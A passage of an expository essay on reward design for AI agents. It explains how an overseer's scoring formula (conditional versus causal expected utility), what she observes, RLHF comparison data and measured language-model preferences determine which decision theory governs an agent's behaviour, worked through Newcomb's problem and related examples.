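| | Bridge would hold (99%) | Bridge would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
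|---|---|---|---|
| Best action only: drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Best action only: stay put | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Utilities: drive | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Utilities: stay put | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

Hugh ranks the two actions correctly in both cases under either scheme, but Arthur drives under the first and stays put under the second. Staying put when the bridge would have held lowers utility by 0.005, and driving when it collapses lowers it by 0.995. The first scheme treats these mistakes as equally bad, so Arthur only tries to avoid the more likely one.

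If Arthur knew exactly what Hugh would say, rating the best action 1 and the rest 0 would work. Christiano explains on Arbital that ratings between 0 and 1 matter because Arthur is uncertain, and he gives two ways for Hugh to account for this. Hugh can rate actions by what was best given the information available beforehand, so that driving gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Or he can rate them by the utilities of their outcomes, as in the lower half of the table.

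Christiano thinks Hugh should probably rate Arthur's choices both by what was best beforehand and by utilities. To rate by what was best beforehand, Hugh has to know what Arthur knew and which possibilities he was considering. Otherwise Hugh might punish a sensible risk or reward a reckless one. Rating by utilities avoids this problem because Arthur supplies the probabilities himself, but Hugh has to get the utilities right.

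### Which changes of scale are harmless

For a single choice, the overseer can multiply all her scores by the same positive number and add the same constant to all of them. Every action's expected score changes in the same way, so the best action stays the best. (When an agent collects scores over a sequence of decisions, adding a constant at each step can change what it does.)

Other changes can alter Arthur's choice. If Hugh adds 0.01 to the rating of driving, its expected rating rises from 0.99 to 1, and Arthur drives. Arthur also drives if Hugh refuses to give any rating below 0.9. A collapse then lowers the rating by only 0.1, so driving has an expected rating of 0.999.

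Multiplying utilities by a different number in each state of the world is also unsafe, and Hugh in effect does this when he picks out only the best action. If the bridge would hold, the utilities are 1 and 0.995, and subtracting 0.995 and then multiplying by 200 gives 1 and 0. If the bridge would collapse, the utilities are 0 and 0.995, and multiplying by about 1.005 gives 0 and 1. Each change is harmless on its own, but together they make the loss from unnecessary caution about 200 times larger relative to the loss from a collapse.

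The overseer might add a constant that differs between states but is the same for every action. This makes no difference at the bridge, because Arthur's choice neither affects the bridge nor gives any evidence about it. It can matter in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she subtracts 1,000,000 from the score whenever the opaque box is full. Taking one box then scores 0 and taking both scores 1,000, whatever the predictor forecast. An agent that follows CDT still takes both boxes. An agent that follows EDT used to compare 900,000 with 101,000 and take one box. Now it compares 0 with 1,000 and takes both.

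### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers of chatbots rarely measure utilities with gambles. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two responses to a prompt and say which is better, and a program fits a score to each response. The usual model for this, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, is

P(a chosen over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b)))).

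The program searches for the scores u that make the observed choices most probable. The difference between two scores measures how reliably people choose the higher-scored response over the other. A difference of 1 means they choose it about 73% of the time, and a difference of 4.6 means about 99%.

The scores are also vNM utilities if the size of the difference between two scores is proportional to the difference in vNM utility, by the same factor for every pair. People would have to make more mistakes when less is at stake, at exactly the rate in the formula. There is little reason to expect this in general. Suppose 99% of people choose "on time" over "late", and 99% choose "late" over "injury". From these two comparisons, the model gives injury 0, late 4.6 and on time 9.2. On a scale from 0 to 1, "late" gets 0.5, so the agent would accept almost an even chance of injuring someone to avoid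 a late delivery.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes the same point about chatbots. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of any two responses, which isn't enough to estimate how often people would choose each. If everyone always makes the same choice, no finite difference in scores fits best, so the size of the gap depends on the program's penalty on large scores.

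Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can solve this problem using comparisons alone. Suppose two chatbots respond differently to two prompts, and each gives the better response to one. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any method that learns only from comparisons gives both developers the same chatbot, even though they prefer different ones.

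Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five people gave more than 25,000 of these valuations in total and said each took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. To test whether the amounts were useful, the researchers asked people to compare two whole models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model people preferred in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on the choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% for the amounts and 33.33% for the choices.

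With realistic training, the gain was smaller and less consistent. The model trained on amounts beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of contests on a standard test, against 3.8% for the model trained on choices, but it did worse where the responses differed only in style. The amounts were also hypothetical. An overseer who reads them as vNM utilities must also assume that she is risk-neutral in money. Comparisons between gambles avoid this assumption, because they are standard gambles with yes-or-no answers. Whitfill and Slocum suggest studying ratings based on choices between lotteries in later work.

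How much can a system lose by learning only from comparisons? Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, study a model that has learned several strategies for answering queries and must decide which to use. In their simplest example it can't tell three queries apart, so it has to use one strategy for all of them. The numbers below fit their conditions:

| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
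|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that here gives a strategy two points for each query where it is best, one where it is second and none where it is worst. RLHF picks A, which has the most points, although C has the highest total utility. C does well on every query but is never the best. Staying put at the bridge is similar, since it is nearly as good as driving when the bridge holds and much better when it doesn't.

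Zhao and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can occur with any method of learning from comparisons, even with unlimited data and no mistakes. For every method, some utility function makes the best achievable model better than the one the method learns, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is a worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

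If people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula above and the developer knows this, the developer can use the frequency of mistakes to infer how strongly people prefer one response to another, and so avoid the loss. In a variant where the probability of choosing a is u(a) / (u(a) + u(b)), the worst case is still bad, because the loss factor grows with the number of strategies itself. A few direct ratings help a great deal. One known method keeps the loss below a fixed factor using a number of ratings that grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies.

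Zhao and colleagues also ran a practical test, in which they found two correct answers to each of 50 reasoning and mathematics questions. One answer in each pair included checking or redoing earlier steps. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human judge, preferred the more direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Yet checking is a good general strategy for a model that can't predict when it will make a mistake.

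### When the people comparing disagree

A different problem arises when the comparisons come from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 20 units for the rest. Including it raises utility by 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of the comparisons, so that answer gets the higher fitted score.

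Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by their Borda count, which here means the average probability that people choose a response over the others. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, and a mild further condition holds. Even then, the differences between scores may not match the differences in average utility. In general, no method can always recover even the order of the average utilities from such comparisons.

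Their own method gives each response a range of possible scores, and a wide range can indicate disagreement. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave, ordinary scores were higher for the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Scoring each response by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13.4%, but also lowered accuracy in judging helpfulness from 68.2% to 66.2%. This may be a sensible precaution, but an agent trained on the bottom of the range no longer maximises average utility.

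Whitfill and Slocum face a related question when they combine payments from several people. They divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums doesn't dominate. This would only change the scale of one person's utilities, but when several people's utilities are combined, scaling each person's by a different number determines how much each person counts.

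### Do language models have utilities?

A developer can also use a language model as the overseer, in which case its preferences have to fit a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot." They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, in both orders, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that

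P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is like the Bradley–Terry model, except that some outcomes can produce more erratic choices than others.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, preferences were cyclic for fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models were also more decisive, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign of completeness. But a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot indicate that it can't compare the two.

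Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries, because a model can rank outcomes consistently without following expected utility. Some lotteries had stated probabilities, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. For others, such as whether a Democrat wins the 2028 presidential election, the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. The researchers fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices and compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's outcomes. The utilities came from choice frequencies, so the comparison also tests whether such scores can serve as vNM utilities. The gap was smaller in more capable models for both kinds of lottery, but a particular model's gap may still be too large to ignore.

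Critics think the size of these utilities depends heavily on how the questions are worded. The original study estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. One critic reran the released code and found much weaker preferences between nations when the question spelled out what each choice would give up. A co-author of the study replied that different wordings can describe different situations, but agreed that the models don't have a single utility function. He added that letting models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to one. This variation is a serious limitation because an overseer needs the same utilities from one question to the next.

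*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that its preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) examines the four axioms separately, which can show which ones a model violates when it departs from expected utility.

Even a consistent set of answers may have little to do with how a model acts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-utility option in just over 60% of open-ended questions. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models in four areas, including countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between the utilities and the models' behaviour.

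An overseer also needs probabilities to turn utilities into expected scores, and language models can get those wrong too. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites Qiu and colleagues, who found that language models do not correctly apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Training the models on the predictions of a program that follows the rule greatly improved their performance.

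## Choosing how the overseer computes an action's expected utility

Once the overseer has measured U, she can rank any two lotteries. But her agent chooses between actions, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) theorem doesn't show how to work out which lottery an action amounts to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) therefore concludes that the theorem doesn't yet give us a decision theory. The theorem's lotteries have known probabilities, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has to judge for herself how likely bad weather is.

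Newcomb's problem adds another difficulty, because two people can agree about everything in the story and still assign different lotteries to the same action. Suppose they both thought beforehand that the agent was equally likely to take one box or both, so the opaque box had an even chance of being full.

| Action | Lottery on the news of the action | Lottery if something outside sets the action |
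|---|---|---|
| One box | 90% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing | 50% chance of $1,000,000, otherwise nothing |
| Both boxes | 10% chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 | 50% chance of $1,001,000, otherwise $1,000 |

As before, the lotteries in the middle column are worth 900,000 and 101,000, and those in the right-hand column are worth 500,000 and 501,000. EDT compares the actions using the middle column, and CDT uses the right-hand one. Both use the same U, so the overseer can't choose between them by measuring U more carefully. When Allan Gibbard and William Harper set out the difference between the two theories in 1978, they defined both kinds of expected utility from a single assessment of how desirable each fully described outcome is.

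### From actions to lotteries

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a theory in which people supply their own probabilities. He divided the world into states, which the person can't control, and treated an act f as a list that gives an outcome f(s) for each state s. The act's expected utility is

Σ u(f(s)) × P(s),

where the sum runs over the states. Savage proved that if someone's preferences between acts satisfy his axioms, they determine both halves of this formula. There is exactly one probability function P that fits, and u is fixed except for its scale and zero point. The basic idea is that bets reveal beliefs. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely.

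Savage's formula uses the same P(s) for every act, so the states have to be independent of the act. In Newcomb's problem, we can meet this condition in two ways. We could take the states to be "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", since the agent's choice doesn't affect which is true. If the two states are equally likely, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. Or we could take the states to be "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", since the predictor is right 90% of the time whatever the agent chooses. The calculation is then the same as EDT's, with 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both.

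So Savage's formula can favour either action, depending on how the states are defined. The choice has no effect on the contents of the box, but it is evidence about them. If the states are instead whether the predictor is right or wrong, the choice is not evidence about which state holds, but it helps to cause it, since the forecast is already fixed. Causal decision theorists insist that the states be causally independent of the choice. In David Lewis's 1981 version of CDT, each state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does.

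The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection to Savage. Suppose someone is deciding whether to give up smoking. Smoking affects how long she will live, so we can't divide the states by her lifespan, as would be natural, and have to use something like her body's tendency to react to smoke. We therefore need to know which states she considers independent of her acts before we can work out her beliefs from her preferences, although Savage wanted to derive those beliefs from the preferences.

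His theorem also needs preferences over every possible way of assigning outcomes to states. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. A person may reasonably have no preferences about acts she thinks impossible.

Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 avoids these problems by treating acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions, which can be true or false. Each has a probability and a desirability. If a proposition p can be true in several mutually exclusive ways p₁, …, pₙ, its desirability is

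Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p).

For example, "the agent takes one box" can be true whether the opaque box is full or empty. The weights are the probabilities that the box is full (0.9) and empty (0.1) given that the agent takes one box, so the desirability is 900,000. The desirability of an action is its expected utility under EDT. The states don't have to be independent of the action, because the formula uses their probabilities given the action.

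The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem. Its main axiom, Averaging, requires "p or q" to rank between p and q when they can't both be true. For instance, the prospect of visiting one of two museums can't be better than visiting the better one or worse than visiting the worse one. But preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms determine probabilities and utilities less precisely than preferences that satisfy Savage's. Two probability functions can fit the same preferences but differ on which of two events is more likely. The utilities may also vary by more than scale and zero point, unless there is no limit to how good or bad things can get.

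An overseer doesn't have to infer utilities or probabilities from preferences between actions if she has measured U with gambles of known probability and takes her other probabilities from a model of the world. If she does have to infer them, the philosopher James Joyce pointed out that further conditions on a person's judgments of which events are more likely make the utility and probability functions as definite as Savage's.

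In 1999 Joyce also proved a more general theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields either EDT or CDT, depending on how one interprets the probability of an outcome given an act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* likewise separates Jeffrey's framework for describing beliefs and desires from the rule for choosing an act. Jeffrey first used EDT as the rule, but one can also calculate causal expected utilities within his framework.

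In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, Halpern and Piermont prove a theorem about interventions in Judea Pearl's sense. In their example, the US Federal Reserve wants high employment and low inflation, and can set a high or low interest rate. A high rate keeps inflation low but reduces employment if the economy is growing slowly. The high rate has a utility of 2 if growth is fast and 0 if growth is slow, while a low rate has a utility of 1 in either case. The Fed should therefore choose the high rate if it thinks fast growth is more likely than not.

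Their theorem works backwards from such preferences to beliefs about causes. Suppose an official who cares about inflation sees no difference between raising the rate and raising it while also forcing inflation to be low. She must think that the higher rate would lower inflation anyway. If her preferences between interventions satisfy the axioms, some causal model, probabilities and utilities fit them, and she always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. (She may be unsure about growth, but not about the causal equations.)

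Since consistent preferences can fit either theory, the overseer can't choose between EDT and CDT on grounds of consistency alone.

### The variables in Oesterheld's model

Oesterheld puts the agent, its overseer and the world into one causal model, so that both theories apply to the same problem.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's action | One box or both |
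| H | The history of the environment, which determines U | The forecast, the boxes and the payout |
| Hp | The agent's causal past: the part of H that may influence A | The agent's disposition, the forecast and the contents of the box |
| Hf | The agent's causal future: the part of H that A may influence | The money the agent leaves with |
| O | What the overseer observes of H before scoring | The money, some clue about it, or nothing |
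| Er | Information about how to calculate the score that only the overseer has | How much she values an extra dollar |
| R | The score | The number she gives the agent |

The forecast belongs in Hp even though it doesn't influence the action. Oesterheld assumes that anything in H outside Hp and Hf is independent of the action, and the forecast is not independent of it.

In the causal graph, one arrow runs from Hp to A and another from A to Hf. Any part of H may influence O. Arrows run from A, O and Er to R because the overseer calculates the score from the action she sees, her observation and her private information. No arrow runs directly from H to R, so she learns about the world only through the action and her observation.

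The action therefore influences the future and is evidence about the past that produced it. The intervention do(a) removes the arrow from Hp to A, so only the influence on the future remains.

The model includes Er because a human overseer may have values that can't be expressed in a form the agent's program can use. For example, she may know how much a late delivery matters to her without being able to write it as code. The overseer knows Er and everything the agent knows.

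### Two ways to score and two ways to maximise

U depends on the whole history, and the overseer usually sees only part of it, so she has to estimate. In many applications of reinforcement learning, the program that gives the reward has access to the full state of the world and can skip this step. Otherwise she can calculate the score r from the particular values er, a and o in either of two ways:

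- the conditional formula: r = E[U(H) | er, a, o]
- the causal formula: r = E[U(H) | er, do(a), o]

Suppose that after the agent has chosen, a clerk tells the overseer whether the opaque box was full. The clerk is right 80% of the time, whatever was in the box and whatever the agent did. If the clerk says "full" after the agent takes one box, the conditional formula combines two pieces of evidence, the action and the report. The probability that the box was full is

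(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.973.

The causal formula uses the report but not what the action reveals about the forecast. It starts from an even chance and gives

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The same calculation for both boxes gives probabilities of 0.308 and 0.8. The scores, to the nearest thousand, are:

| What the overseer sees | Formula | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
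| Only the action | Conditional | 900,000 | 101,000 |
| Only the action | Causal | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| The action, and a report of "full" | Conditional | 973,000 | 309,000 |
| The action, and a report of "full" | Causal | 800,000 | 801,000 |

If the agent takes one box, the report of "full" agrees with what the action suggests, and the gap between the two formulas shrinks from 400,000 to 173,000. If it takes both, the report contradicts what the action suggests, and the gap grows to 492,000. If the overseer could see the money itself, the two formulas would give the same score.

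The formulas also require different knowledge. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* explains that an overseer can estimate conditional expectations by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording their choices and payoffs. To estimate causal expectations, she needs either a causal model she trusts or an experiment that assigns actions to agents at random. In such an experiment, the predictor must be unable to foresee the assignments. Otherwise it would fill the boxes to match them, and the results would wrongly suggest that taking one box causes the million to be there.

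Oesterheld's causal formula uses Pearl's version of CDT, which is one of several. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the weights should be the probabilities of statements such as "if the agent took one box, the box would be full". This works in Newcomb's problem but is less suitable when the action is tossing a coin, because there may be no fact about how an untossed coin would have landed. The versions recommend the same actions wherever their background assumptions hold.

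The agent's task is to maximise R. It doesn't yet know what the overseer will observe or what private information she has, so it has to average over the scores she might give. It can do this in two ways as well:

- as EDT recommends, by choosing the action with the highest E[R | a]
- as CDT recommends, by choosing the action with the highest E[R | do(a)]

The overseer therefore uses a decision theory to estimate U from the action and her observation, and the agent uses one to predict R from the action. The two theories can differ, for example when an agent that follows CDT has an overseer who uses the conditional formula, or the reverse. Which theory then governs the agent's behaviour with respect to U depends on what the overseer observes.

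For brevity, Oesterheld says that an overseer "uses EDT" if she scores by the conditional formula and "uses CDT" if she scores by the causal one. These labels describe her calculation, not her philosophical views. An overseer who accepts CDT may have good reason to use the conditional formula.

### The dilemma of an overseer who accepts CDT

Suppose an overseer who accepts CDT sees her agent take both boxes and learns nothing else. Because the predictor is right 90% of the time, she lowers her probability that the opaque box is full to 10%. Her best estimate of the utility achieved is then 101,000, which is also what the conditional formula gives.

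Oesterheld points out that two-boxers have to accept this about their own choices too. Someone who took both boxes and still expected the million would be disagreeing with one-boxers about how good the predictor is, not about how to choose rationally. Causal decision theorists accept the conditional formula as an estimate of what has happened but object to using it to decide what to do.

The overseer can't easily separate these uses, because the agent will decide by whatever formula determines its score. If she sees only the action and scores it by the conditional formula, taking one box scores 900,000 and taking both scores 101,000. The agent then takes one box, which she considers a mistake. If she uses the causal formula, taking both boxes scores 1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both, as she wants. But she then has to give it a score of 501,000 when she believes it achieved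 101,000. If it had taken one box, its score would have been 400,000 too low.

An overseer who accepts EDT doesn't face this dilemma, because she thinks the conditional formula is right both for estimating what the agent achieved and for choosing an action.

Oesterheld suggests that the overseer's main goal is arguably to get the agent to choose correctly. If so, an overseer who accepts CDT might prefer the causal formula. Its inaccurate scores would still be a problem if she also used them to judge whether the agent was worth running. To avoid this, she could calculate both scores, give the agent the causal one and keep the conditional one for her own records.

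When the overseer chooses the formula also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to become disposed to take one box before facing Newcomb's problem, even if taking one box is irrational when the time comes. The disposition causes the predictor to put the million in the box.

An overseer who chooses her formula before the predictor examines the agent is in a similar position. Suppose again that she will see only the action. If she scores by the conditional formula, she makes the agent a one-boxer, and the predictor will probably notice. Under CDT, choosing the conditional formula is worth 900,000, while choosing the causal formula is worth 101,000. She therefore has a causal reason to use the conditional formula, although she will still think that the agent gives up $1,000 when it leaves the clear box. If the boxes'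 contents are already fixed when she chooses, she doesn't have this reason, and the dilemma returns.

### Scoring by a rule

The overseer could avoid both formulas by scoring actions by a rule alone. Oesterheld calls this rewarding the agent "deontologically", after the ethical theories that judge some acts right or wrong regardless of their consequences. For example, the overseer might give a delivery car 1 if it keeps to the speed limit and 0 if it doesn't, which requires no probabilities. If the agent knows the rule, its decision theory doesn't matter, because the action alone determines the score, so E[R | a] and E[R | do(a)] are equal.

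But the car would get full marks for stopping in the middle of the road. It would also keep to the speed limit even if its passenger would die without quick treatment. The overseer would have to foresee such cases and write exceptions for them. If she scores actions by expected utility, she has to value the outcomes and estimate their probabilities, but she doesn't need a separate rule for each situation.

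She can also include some rules in U. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programme in ethics that represents rules about conduct by specifying outcomes in more detail. For example, "on time, after speeding" and "on time, within the limit" could be separate outcomes with different utilities. In Oesterheld's model, U depends only on the history, so the history has to include whether the car broke the limit. Speeding then lowers utility by a finite amount, so the agent will still speed if the expected benefit is large enough.

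Absolute prohibitions are harder to include. An absolute ban on killing raises the same difficulty as refusing to accept any chance of a bridge collapse, because almost every car journey carries a tiny chance of killing someone. A speed limit avoids this difficulty because it applies to the action itself, and the overseer can check whether the car obeyed it without estimating probabilities.

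## Working out which decision theory governs the agent's behaviour

To find out whether the agent's decision theory or its overseer's governs the agent's behaviour, we can compare each action's expected score with its expected utility. If the expected score of every action a equals E[U | a], the agent chooses as EDT recommends to someone who cares about U, even if the agent follows CDT. If it equals E[U | do(a)], the agent chooses as CDT recommends. Oesterheld found that which theory governs the behaviour depends on how the overseer learns about U.

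### Two ways to learn about U

Two versions of Newcomb's problem differ in what the overseer sees. In the first, she eventually sees how much money the agent has made. If she sees $1,000,000, she gives a score of 1,000,000 and doesn't need to know which boxes the agent took. In the second, she never sees the money, because someone secretly spends it on things that raise U, so she has to estimate U from the agent's choice alone.

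The first version is an example of outcome-based scoring, in which the overseer sees enough of the world that the action tells her nothing more about U. Two equations define it, numbered here as in Oesterheld's paper:

(5) E[U | er, a, o] = E[U | er, o]

(6) E[U | er, do(a), o] = E[U | er, o]

As before, o is what the overseer observes and er is her private information about how to calculate the score. Equation 5 means that, once she has both, learning the action doesn't change her estimate of U. Equation 6 means that an intervention on the action doesn't change it either. Both equations have to hold for every combination that can occur. An agent that takes one box can't leave with $1,001,000, so that combination doesn't matter. The overseer doesn't have to see everything. If she cares only whether a parcel arrived on time, for example, a delivery receipt is enough.

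The second version is an example of action-based scoring, in which the overseer learns about U only from the action:

(7) E[U | er, a, o] = E[U | er, a]

(8) E[U | er, do(a), o] = E[U | er, do(a)]

Here the observation o gives the overseer no information beyond what she learns from the action. Oesterheld suggests an example less contrived than secret spending. Suppose the agent's decisions are correlated with those of other agents in distant parts of the world. If the overseer cares about what those agents do but can't observe them, her own agent's action is her only evidence about it.

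Outcome-based scoring requires both of its equations, because either can hold without the other. For example, suppose a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and an overseer cares only about cancer and observes nothing. Equation 6 holds because making someone smoke doesn't change her risk of cancer. Equation 5 fails because learning that she smokes raises the estimate of that risk.

For the opposite case, suppose a perfect predictor puts $1,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts one-boxing and nothing if it forecasts two-boxing. The agent leaves with $1,000 either way, so equation 5 holds even if the overseer observes nothing. But equation 6 fails, because taking the second box still causes the agent to have $1,000 more than it otherwise would.

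### The law of total expectation

The law of total expectation often makes it easy to work out the agent's average over the scores it might get. According to the law, the average of one's later expected values, weighted by their probabilities, equals one's present expected value:

E[U | a] = Σ P(er, o | a) × E[U | er, a, o],

where the sum runs over everything the overseer might learn.

For example, suppose the agent takes one box, and the clerk who is right 80% of the time is about to report to the overseer. Before the report, she expects a utility of 900,000. The clerk will say "full" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, which would raise her estimate to 972,973. He will say "empty" with probability 0.26, which would lower it to 692,308. The average is

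0.74 × 972,973 + 0.26 × 692,308 = 900,000.

She knows the report will change her estimate, but she can't expect the change to go in a particular direction. If she could, she should have changed her estimate already. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) states this rule in terms of probabilities: merely thinking about data one might collect should not change one's present probabilities.

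The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* illustrates this with the witch trials that the confessor Friedrich Spee described. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had detained her. But if fleeing makes guilt more probable, staying has to make it less probable, since the two resulting probabilities must average to the accusers' initial probability.

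The law also applies to interventions. Learning that someone has intervened isn't always like learning an ordinary fact, but Oesterheld points out that the probabilities given do(a) still form a probability distribution, and the law holds for all of them. Therefore

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(er, o | do(a)) × E[U | er, do(a), o].

In both versions, the weights and the estimates come from the same distribution. If they come from different distributions, the average may not equal either kind of expected utility. For example, an agent that follows CDT thinks that taking one box has no effect on the clerk's report, so it gives "full" and "empty" a probability of 0.5 each. If its overseer scores by the conditional formula, the agent's expected score for taking one box is 0.5 × 972,973 + 0.5 × 692,308 = 832,640. The expected utility of this action is 900,000 under EDT and 500,000 under CDT.

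### The eight combinations

Two kinds of scoring, two theories the agent might follow and two formulas the overseer might use make eight combinations. The last two columns show which theory governs the agent's behaviour with respect to U. As before, an overseer "uses EDT" if she scores by the conditional formula and "uses CDT" if she scores by the causal one.

| Agent uses | Overseer uses | Result under outcome-based scoring | Result under action-based scoring |
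|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | CDT | CDT |
| CDT | EDT | CDT | EDT |
| EDT | CDT | EDT | CDT |
| EDT | EDT | EDT | EDT |

If the overseer sees the outcome, she scores the agent by the utility achieved, and the agent pursues that utility using its own decision theory. If she sees only the action, her decision theory governs the agent's behaviour, because the agent has to consider what she will conclude from the action, and that depends on her formula for expected utility.

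When the agent and its overseer use the same decision theory, we need only the law of total expectation. If both use EDT, the agent's expected score is the right-hand side of the first version of the law, which equals E[U | a]. If both use CDT, the expected score is the right-hand side of the second version, which equals E[U | do(a)]. Neither argument uses equations 5 to 8, so both results hold whatever the overseer observes.

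### Proof for outcome-based scoring

Suppose the agent uses CDT and its overseer uses EDT. Under outcome-based scoring:

1. E[R | do(a)] = Σ P(er, o | do(a)) × E[U | er, a, o]. The agent takes each score the overseer might give and weights it by its probability under the intervention.
2. This equals Σ P(er, o | do(a)) × E[U | er, do(a), o]. By equations 5 and 6, both expected values equal E[U | er, o], so we can replace one with the other.
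3. This equals E[U | do(a)], by the law of total expectation.

The agent therefore ranks actions as CDT does. If the agent uses EDT and its overseer uses CDT, the weights are P(er, o | a). We can use Equations 5 and 6 to make the opposite replacement, and the law then gives E[U | a].

Step 2 only requires the two formulas to give the same score, so the result is slightly more general than equations 5 and 6 imply. Suppose the overseer looks into the opaque box but doesn't see the agent's winnings. Both equations fail, because she still needs to know the action to decide whether to add the $1,000 from the clear box. But the two formulas give the same total, so the agent's theory still governs the agent's behaviour.

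In Newcomb's problem, the choice of an agent that follows EDT depends on whether it sees the contents of the boxes first. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* discusses a version in which the agent sees them before choosing. Its choice then gives it no information about the contents, so even under EDT it does better to take both boxes. When only the overseer sees the contents, and only after the choice, the choice is still evidence to the agent about what the boxes contain, so under EDT it takes one box.

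### Proof for action-based scoring

With action-based scoring, the same agent and overseer produce the opposite result. The proof uses a rule about when an intervention can be treated as an ordinary observation. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, lists three rules for simplifying expressions that contain do(). Rule 2 concerns exchanging actions and observations. In the simple case needed here, it allows us to write

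P(r | do(a)) = P(r | a)

if no path in the causal graph would transmit information between A and R once we had deleted every arrow out of A.

Deleting the arrows that lead out of the action removes the action's own influence on the score. Any connection that remains must have another source, such as a common cause. If no connection remains, the score depends on the action in the same way whether the agent chose the action or something outside the agent set it.

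The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Causal Models* also gives an earlier formulation by Pearl, which some people find more intuitive. It adds a variable that works like a switch. When the switch is off, the action has its usual causes, and any other setting fixes the action directly. In our case, Rule 2 applies if, once we know the action, we would learn nothing more about the score from the switch's position.

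Under action-based scoring, the overseer calculates the score from the action and her private information Er. If we delete the arrow from A to R, only Er still influences the score, and nothing connects Er to the action. Rule 2 therefore applies:

1. E[R | do(a)] = E[R | a], by Rule 2.
2. This equals Σ P(er | a) × E[U | er, a], because by equation 7 the score doesn't depend on o.
3. This equals E[U | a], by the law of total expectation.

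So an agent that uses CDT ranks actions as EDT does.

If the agent uses EDT and its overseer uses CDT, equation 8 gives

E[R | a] = Σ P(er | a) × E[U | er, do(a)].

The overseer's private information, er, is independent of the action, so P(er | a) and P(er | do(a)) both equal P(er). We can therefore replace P(er | a) with P(er | do(a)), and the law of total expectation then gives E[U | do(a)].

Rule 2 doesn't help with outcome-based scoring in Newcomb's problem. The agent's disposition affects its action, and it also affects what the overseer sees, through the forecast and the money. This path between action and score remains after we delete the arrows out of A.

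### All eight combinations in Newcomb's problem

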